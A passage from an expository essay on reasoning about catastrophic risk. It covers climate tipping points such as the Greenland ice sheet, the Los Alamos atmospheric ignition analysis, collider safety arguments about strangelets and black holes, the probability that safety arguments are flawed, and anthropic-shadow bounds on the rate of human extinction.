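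Even near-certainty would not be enough without two further assumptions. One is that the level has no effect on when a pending catastrophe occurs. Liski and Salanié assume this for tractability, but note that in many other models a lower level delays the catastrophe. In the fixed-damage example, a loss of 1,000 at a discount rate of 1.25% corresponds to losing 12.5 a year. A future in which the catastrophe is already pending, with a mean delay of 20 years, is then worth 12.5/(0.05 + 0.0125) = 200. If restraint doubled the mean delay to 40 years, that future would be worth 333. The extra 133 is more than the planner could gain from six further units.

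In *On optimal economic response to catastrophic climate change risks*, Tsur and Zemel conclude that emissions should gradually come to a halt. They point out that a chance of catastrophe makes the future count for less, as a higher discount rate would, which seems to favour present consumption. But when emissions affect the chance of catastrophe, they also affect how much the future counts.

The other assumption is that nobody can cancel a catastrophe once it has been triggered. If a quick return below the threshold could cancel it before it became unstoppable, a high legacy would be a reason to retreat at once, even if the damage were fixed.

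The fatalistic result therefore follows from its payoffs, but those payoffs describe a narrow set of cases. Following it is reasonable for someone who knows that restraint can't prevent, delay or soften the damage, but thinking it quite likely that the damage is done is not enough. The result also creates a bad incentive that is absent from a model with a single planner, because a country that raised the level recklessly could cite the resulting legacy as a reason to continue.

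Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy may explain why similar countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Liski and Salanié read this as belief in a high legacy, and the stricter early policies of Finland and Norway as belief in a low one. By their account, excess deaths over the three years were comparable. This interpretation is possible, but only under the first theorem. If Swedish officials had thought that fewer infections would greatly soften a breakdown of the health system, belief in a high legacy would have been a reason for a stricter lockdown. The example also shows how easily "we cannot stop this" can be confused with "this has already begun".

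### The Greenland ice sheet

Liski and Salanié's leading example of a catastrophe that may already be under way is the melting of Greenland's ice sheet. It holds enough water to raise sea levels by about seven metres. As its surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Gutiérrez-González, Robinson and colleagues note that simulations with up to 4 °C of global warming show a threshold beyond which the ice sheet eventually disappears.

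Estimates of the threshold differ widely. Meteorological Technology International reports that earlier research put it between 1 °C and 3 °C of global warming. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) uses a simplified model, fitted to the output of a detailed one, in which the present ice sheet stops being stable at 1.52 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* describes previous work on the threshold as controversial and combines a climate model with an ice-sheet model. According to Gizmodo, that study links the threshold to 3.4 °C, with the ice disappearing over 8,000 to 40,000 years.

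Some researchers express the threshold as a carbon budget instead. Meteorological Technology International describes 20,000-year simulations by the researcher Höning, in which the southern part of the ice sheet passed its tipping point after emissions of 1,000 gigatons of carbon. A more recent study of when the ice loss becomes irreversible doesn't settle the temperature either. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* says the team will next try to find out at which temperatures or carbon dioxide concentrations the ice sheet would move between its stable states.

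If the threshold is near 1.5 °C, people may be about to cross it or may already have done so, but if it is 3.4 °C, they are well short of it. The legacy therefore depends mainly on how much weight each model deserves, and waiting will do little to settle that. Suppose, for illustration, that the legacy is 30% and the mean delay is 1,000 years. After 50 years without a collapse, the legacy would still be 29%, and it would take 3,000 years without one to bring it down to 2.1%. A scientist quoted in Inside Climate News' *Greenland’s Nearing a Climate Tipping Point* similarly says that major consequences may already be on the way even though nobody can see them yet.

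Such long delays also make the discount rate very important. At 1.25% a year, a loss with a mean delay of 1,000 years counts for only 7% of the same loss today. At 0.1%, it counts for half. A planner using the higher rate could largely ignore Greenland even after concluding that a collapse had probably begun. The decision to ignore it would depend almost entirely on the discount rate, not on evidence about the ice.

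Greenland differs from the model in ways that mostly strengthen the case for retreat. Liski and Salanié's planner sees nothing until the catastrophe occurs, but scientists can watch the ice sheet shrink and study how it responded to earlier warm periods. Inside Climate News reports new evidence that much of the ice melted in the distant past when temperatures were only slightly higher than today's. It adds that how much melts this time, and how fast, depends largely on how long temperatures stay above the threshold.

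Temperature might therefore exceed the threshold for a while without committing the whole ice sheet to melting. Li and colleagues describe a way to model this, which Crépin and Nævdal call inertia risk. Stress builds up in a system while the level is high and drains away at a rate proportional to the stress, and the collapse begins only when the stress passes its own threshold. If 2% of the stress drains away each year and the level stays constant, stress starting from zero takes about 35 years to reach half its final value. Holding the level constant is not enough to make it safe, because stress continues to build. But lowering the level soon enough may prevent a collapse that holding it there would have caused.

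## Calculation in place of trial: atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

A planner who faces an unknown threshold can at least stop at the highest level reached so far. Some acts don't allow this, because the first full trial is either harmless or an irreversible catastrophe. Physicists faced this choice with the first atomic bomb and with two particle colliders, and each time they went ahead based on calculations and observations of nature. The argument for doing so is that well-tested physical laws also hold in places where nobody has tested them.

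### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere through nuclear fusion. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction, and the reaction heated the neighbouring air enough to keep itself going, it could spread around the world.

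Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the case against atmospheric ignition in a Los Alamos report dated 1946. A nuclear reaction in air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Fast fragments from each reaction heat the surrounding nuclei, but the hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which radiate as they heat up. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything.

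Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the three physicists assumed the worst case, that two nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then, the energy losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about twice the gains.

They had two further reasons not to worry about that narrow margin. To start a reaction at 100 billion degrees, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air more than 50 metres in radius. That would require a fission bomb to burn about 1,500 tonnes of material with perfect efficiency, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a sphere that large, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy.

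Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by saying that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They could not rule out that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also noted that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

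None of this gives a probability, but a famous one comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Reporting a conversation with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, she wrote that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no way to derive such a figure from the physicists' analysis. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

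Kent nevertheless infers that Compton considered a three-in-a-million risk roughly the highest acceptable in wartime. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### The reaction that the designers left out

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached other islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to the designers' model of the explosion. The designers understood the theory but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

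Castle Bravo is a reason for caution about the ignition report. Both calculations came from Los Alamos and concerned nuclear reactions that nobody had fully measured, and everyone involved knew the stakes were high. The Bravo designers were wrong by a factor of two to four, and an error of that size in the energy gains would have eliminated the ignition report's safety margin at 100 billion degrees.

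The ignition argument, however, was better protected against error. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield, so they could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even if their narrowest margin had failed, no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. Neither protection helps against a process that nobody has thought of, such as the lithium-7 reaction that the Bravo designers missed.

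### Collisions that nature has already run

With particle colliders, physicists could add observation to theory, because similar collisions have been happening in nature for billions of years. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up in 2000 and collided heavy nuclei such as gold. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, mainly collides protons, at higher energies. Public concern focused on three possible disasters:

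- Vacuum decay: empty space may not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a more stable one, and the change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- Strangelets: small lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, convert them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.
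- Black holes: a microscopic black hole might swallow the matter around it and grow.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. They pointed out that a collider could produce a dangerous strangelet only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to matter, those lumps are negatively charged, and a collider can make them. Experts considered each of these conditions unlikely. For vacuum decay, Jaffe's team thought that theory alone could not give a compelling bound, so they turned to cosmic rays, which are very high-energy particles from space.

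Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, make the cosmic-ray argument for the LHC as follows:

1. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts that hits a stationary proton produces a collision as violent as two LHC protons meeting head-on.
2. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years, this comes to more than 3 × 10²² collisions.
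3. The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions. Nature has therefore already run the LHC's entire programme about 100,000 times on Earth, a billion times on the Sun, and 10³¹ times in the visible universe.
4. The Earth, the Sun and the other stars still exist.

How reassuring this is depends on which astronomical bodies we can count as evidence. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 harmless programmes show with 95% confidence only that one more has less than a 3-in-100,000 chance of disaster. At that limit, the expected death toll in a population of eight billion is 240,000. Counting the billion programmes on the Sun lowers it to 24, and only counting those on the stars makes it negligible.

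The argument works best for vacuum decay, because the destruction would spread the same way wherever it began. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened near enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

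### Slow products and dense stars

For strangelets and black holes, the comparison between cosmic rays and colliders is incomplete. When two equal beams meet head-on, their momenta cancel, so a heavy particle made in the collision may come out slowly. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products carry its momentum onwards, so they move at almost the speed of light and could cross the Earth in about four hundredths of a second. Dangerous particles might therefore have been passing harmlessly through the Earth throughout its history, while a slow one from a collider could stay inside it.

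A fast strangelet may break up when it hits other nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and Jaffe and colleagues calculate that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on its surface. But the Moon's survival is no evidence that colliders are safe if strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei and would all break up on their way into the Moon.

The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Their momenta can nearly cancel, so a strangelet made in the collision could be slow. It would eventually drift into a forming star and convert it to strange matter, which would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

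This bound has its own loophole. A strangelet that decayed after, say, a second would never reach a star, but it might last long enough to do damage at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues accept that such assumptions can evade the bounds, but reply that the assumptions don't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely and that theory rules one out anyway.

Black holes needed a separate argument. If gravity behaves as Einstein described, it is much too weak for the LHC to make one. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, though, gravity is far stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has directly detected this radiation. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore asked what would happen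 if this theory were wrong and the black holes were stable.

Most stable black holes produced by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. A charged black hole loses energy as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop those with a mass of up to about half the LHC's collision energy, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Cosmic rays would therefore have left many stable black holes inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.

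A neutral black hole could pass through both the Earth and the Sun. This case is strange because the black hole would have to lose its charge but not evaporate through Hawking radiation, and the two processes depend on very similar principles. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they considered it anyway.

They turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are the remnants of dead stars and dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If such black holes grew quickly, the ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago. How quickly they grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, short-range form to its ordinary one. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest plausible growth inside a star. Their results were:

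- If the change happens at less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do the Earth significant harm.
- If it happens at more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which the black holes would threaten the Earth soon without having already destroyed the white dwarfs. In one version with seven dimensions of space and time, for example, a black hole would take at least 6 billion years to consume the Earth but at most 80 million years to consume a massive white dwarf, and many known white dwarfs are more than a billion years old.

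This argument is stronger than a simple count of collisions because it accounts for the difference between natural collisions and the LHC's, using natural collisions for which that difference doesn't matter. It also depends mostly on how a black hole attracts matter from well outside itself, where physicists have thoroughly tested the relevant laws. But it has more steps than the simple count, so it could go wrong in more places.

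### How small a risk is small enough

The bounds on the risk from strangelets at RHIC were much weaker than the one on vacuum decay. Over ten years of operation, the main bound from Dar, De Rújula and Heinz put the probability of catastrophe below 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the most cautious bound from the Moon's survival was about 10⁻⁵. Kent mainly objects that physicists called such bounds reassuring without considering the size of the loss. With six billion people alive, the first bound allows up to 120 expected deaths and the second up to 60,000. Kent argues that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

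These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the real risk is zero if current theory is right. But someone who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. The alternative is to rely on the theory too, as Jaffe's team eventually did.

Kent also found simple mistakes. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that their main bound, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per ten-year run, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million such runs, and 50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1, so even within their bound RHIC could be more likely than not to destroy the Earth in that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed the remark, tightened the bound to 1 in 100,000 and declined to say what level of risk would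 be acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

Even the tighter bound is optimistic. In a note added in 2015, Kent explains that it is the risk at which we would expect the Moon to have met one dangerous strangelet so far. At that risk, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

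To estimate an acceptable bound, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. If about five people are exposed, this amounts to five deaths in a million years. A catastrophe that killed six billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Also counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to about 10⁻²².

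*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This follows from expected value, but it doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk. People at Brookhaven and CERN discussed one proposal, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent rejects this test on the grounds that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

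A better objection to Kent's limits is that they leave out the benefits. Basic physics might one day save many lives, and the chance of this could easily be greater than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent partly accepts this argument, but replies that anyone who makes it is claiming that the risk is worth taking, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible. He also thinks that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious start to the experiments, could almost certainly have made the bounds much tighter. He accepts that stricter limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

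### When the safety argument may be wrong

A limit of 10⁻²² creates a difficulty of its own, because nobody's reasoning is that reliable. Ord and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. What a safety report calculates is P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for the decision is

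P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the calculated risk is one in a billion, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one, so lowering the calculated figure further makes almost no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the calculated figure were that low and the second term were unchanged, the overall risk would still be about one in a million, as it would if the report had found the catastrophe to be impossible.

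A flaw could also mean that the report overstates the risk. But correcting a calculated risk of one in a billion can lower it by at most one in a billion, and can raise it by far more. The formula makes little difference to a calculated risk of 10%.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Price recounts that NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Someone who trusted the managers but gave the engineers a 1% chance of being right should have estimated the risk at 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,000, which is eleven times the managers' figure.

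### Where the error rates come from

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Each has failed in well-known cases:

- Theory: in the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from its heat loss that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.
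- Model: the designers of Castle Bravo left out lithium-7.
- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The probability that the whole argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If these were 99.99%, 99.9% and 99.9%, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.2%.

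Some of the evidence for such figures comes from retracted papers. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues base their estimate for simple arithmetic on hospital records, in which 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. They guess that risk analysts are more careful and make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz needed about 30 steps to reach their bound for RHIC, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

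These rates are rough guides. Medical retraction rates may be too high for physics, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Still, only an extraordinary argument would have as little as a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed.

The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and it matters just as much. With a calculated risk of one in a billion, the overall risk depends on the two figures like this:

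| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues apply this to the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and conclude that the LHC's safety report should not have been the last word.

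They are right that someone should have argued for the figure, but 0.15% may be less bold than they suggest. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. A mistake in a proof that black holes cannot consume the Earth does not make the black holes more likely to exist. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, found a flaw in RHIC's cosmic-ray argument after the collider had operated for five years, and their corrected bound, below 10⁻¹² a year, was stronger than the original.

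The best guide to the missing figure is probably how likely the disaster would have seemed if nobody had made the argument. Ord and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the objection that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would. Colliders are different because physicists had proposed specific mechanisms for disaster, although these required several unlikely things to be true at once.

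The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are mistaken and that we should take safety reports at face value, the overall risk in their example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the calculated risk.

### Adding independent arguments

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, there is a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. With a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe when both fail, the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if the second argument fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, the term falls only to one in ten million.

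Full independence is hard to achieve. Kent points out that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety and the bounds from cosmic rays were not independent, because physicists needed theoretical assumptions to derive the bounds. If strangelets behaved in some unexpected way, both arguments could fail. Giddings and Mangano did better by having each stage of their argument assume that the previous one had failed. If black holes don't evaporate, they should keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. If they lose their charge as well, the ages of white dwarfs still limit how fast the black holes can grow. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, though a misunderstanding of black holes could still affect more than one stage.

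Independence between people matters too, since colleagues may share assumptions or want the same result. CERN presented its 2003 safety panel as independent, but not the 2008 one. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes all five members of the 2008 panel as physicists from CERN's theory division, although the published review lists one at an institute in Moscow. Mangano sat on that panel and also co-wrote the paper on which its black-hole argument relied, so the review and the paper are not separate checks on each other.

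Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations. They also recommend that a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous while a "blue team" assesses it objectively, with the teams criticizing each other's work over several rounds. They think such measures could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Kent also wants society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to bring in experts with no stake in whether it goes ahead.

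## What survival so far can show about the probability

In the cosmic-ray argument for collider safety, the survival of the Earth and the stars counts as evidence that a disaster is rare. Humanity's survival can serve as similar evidence. There are no past human extinctions to count, but archaeologists know roughly how long humans have survived. A very high extinction rate would be hard to reconcile with such a long record.

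### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the record to limit the yearly probability of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has discovered. If that probability is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so t is roughly 200,000. If μ were 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000, then μt would be 13.8, and humanity's chance of lasting this long would have been e^(−13.8), about one in a million. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. The limits become stricter if the record starts earlier:

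| Start of the record | Years | Yearly rate that gives survival a 1-in-10 chance | Yearly rate that gives it a 1-in-a-million chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (a Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

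The last two rows assume that earlier humans faced the same rate of extinction as we do.

These figures are probabilities of survival given a rate, not probabilities that the rate is that high. Someone who began with overwhelming confidence in a high rate could still believe in one after seeing this evidence. But the evidence is strong, because 200,000 years of survival would favour a rate of 1 in 100 million a year over a rate of 1 in 14,000 by about a million to one.

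The other evidence that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider is consistent with their limits. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

Supervolcanoes look like an exception at first. By one recent estimate, eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once every 17,000 years. At that rate, modern humans would have lived through about a dozen of them, so such eruptions can't usually wipe out humanity. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

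The record concerns only extinction. A disaster that killed 90% of people and left the rest to recover would be consistent with every figure in the table.

### Why the record says little about new technologies

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so only those years count as a record of surviving them, and a technology introduced last year has a record of one year. By the same calculation, the chance of surviving 80 years is one in ten if the yearly rate of extinction by nuclear war is about 1 in 35, and one in a million if the rate is about 1 in 6. Almost nobody thinks the risk is that high, so the record resolves almost none of the real disagreement about it.

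Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is compatible with humanity's long record of survival. The table's upper limits on the probability of natural extinction range from about 0.01% to 0.7% per century. Nearly all of a risk as high as Ord's would therefore have to come from threats that earlier people did not face, or from catastrophes other than extinction.

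Some risks are partly natural. A new disease may come from animals but spread by air travel, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the limits still constrain estimates of these risks. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing extinction must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on the tightest limit. Modern conditions can also reduce a risk. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people now live.

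### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Suppose a researcher looks for ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet protects the heart, because nobody who had died of a heart attack could have been in the group. This bias comes from how the researcher found the sample and is called an observation selection effect.

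Humanity's record may have the same problem, since nobody could find human extinction in their own past. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that are incompatible with the existence of observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be around to see.

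The example in *Anthropic Shadow* has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a period of a million years, and a 10% chance that humanity survives one. Among 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, and people survive in 50 of the second group. That leaves 550 worlds with people in them. Only 50 of these, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as the share of surviving worlds that record one. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the ratio is

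(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the effect and argues that if we exist only because of a long run of luck, a catastrophe that sterilises the Earth may be overdue, and a small human action might be enough to trigger it. But he thinks that in most plausible cases the effect shortens the Earth's habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude, which still leaves millions of years.

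### Whether survival counts as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect disappears once we take all the evidence into account. He accepts the arithmetic of the eruption example but disputes the step from "surviving worlds contain few eruptions" to "someone who sees few eruptions should assume a higher risk".

A slightly longer example shows the error in that step. Suppose there are a million worlds where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, and a million where it is one in eleven. People don't know which kind of world they live in. Each eruption again has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. After eleven periods, the survivors in one world find exactly one eruption in their geological record.

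| | Chance of eruption 50% | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worlds at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Worlds with survivors after 11 periods | 1,390 | 391,000 |
| Of these, worlds with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,600 |

People who find one eruption in eleven periods are about 72 times as likely to be in a world of the safer kind, where the chance of an eruption in each period is one in eleven, as in one of the dangerous kind. This is because about 280 times as many safer worlds survive, which outweighs the fact that a single eruption appears in 39% of surviving dangerous worlds and 10% of surviving safer ones. Looking only at those percentages would wrongly favor the higher rate. Eleven tosses of a biased coin that landed heads once would give the same answer.

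Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A long period of survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, and this evidence exactly cancels the bias in the record that survivors see. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also rejects the anthropic shadow effect, though its author reports being extremely uncertain.

The dispute is therefore about whether people can use their own survival as evidence or have to take it for granted. Someone who takes it for granted still considers the two rates equally likely after eleven periods, however few of the dangerous worlds have survivors. For that person, the single eruption then makes the 50% rate about four times as likely as the other.

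Thomas defends using survival as evidence by imagining Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so for her its survival is clearly evidence that eruptions are rare or rarely fatal. Jack, who lives on Earth, could not have made that discovery. But if they share everything they know about both planets, the only relevant difference left is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. It is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

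The same reasoning explains why David's centenarians are a poor comparison. David learned nothing from their survival because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, their survival would have been good evidence for the diet. Survival is evidence for a hypothesis if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives, even though dead people cannot answer questions.

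A defender of the anthropic shadow can still reject one of Thomas's assumptions, that someone who already knows who they are should match their confidence to the known chances. The alternative is to start by imagining that you know the chances but not which person you are. Suppose you think the world is equally likely to contain ten people or a hundred. You then learn that you are Jacob, who is one of the ten in the first case and one of the hundred in the second. This favours the smaller world by ten to one. If fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, this reasoning can make even Jill's evidence point towards a higher risk than the ordinary calculation would.

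Thomas replies that our judgements about a coin should not depend on how its tosses might affect the number of people who ever exist, or on what we would have thought in the bizarre position of not knowing who we are. That seems right, since otherwise we would need a theory about the future population to estimate an ordinary chance. But philosophers still disagree about which principle to choose.

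### How much the bias could matter

Even if the bias is real, it may make little difference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for it by adding a second random event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. If the probability of this event is constant over time, the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year rises only to about 1 in 12,000, however long the event usually takes to occur. The weaker limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 53,000.

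The correction is small because a high extinction rate would affect when observers appear. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years but usually need a million years to develop science. A few lucky species would develop it early, and those that looked back would typically find a past of about 1,000 years. Humanity's past is 200 times as long, which is hard to explain if the extinction rate is so high.

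The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If no species could study its past in less than 200,000 years, every species that did so would find that it had survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about one in 485 million. (They give one in 200 million, which looks like a slip.) Anyone who preferred the fixed-time explanation would have to be very sure that an early start to science was even less likely than that. Archaeological evidence suggests that the timing of development varies more. Some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

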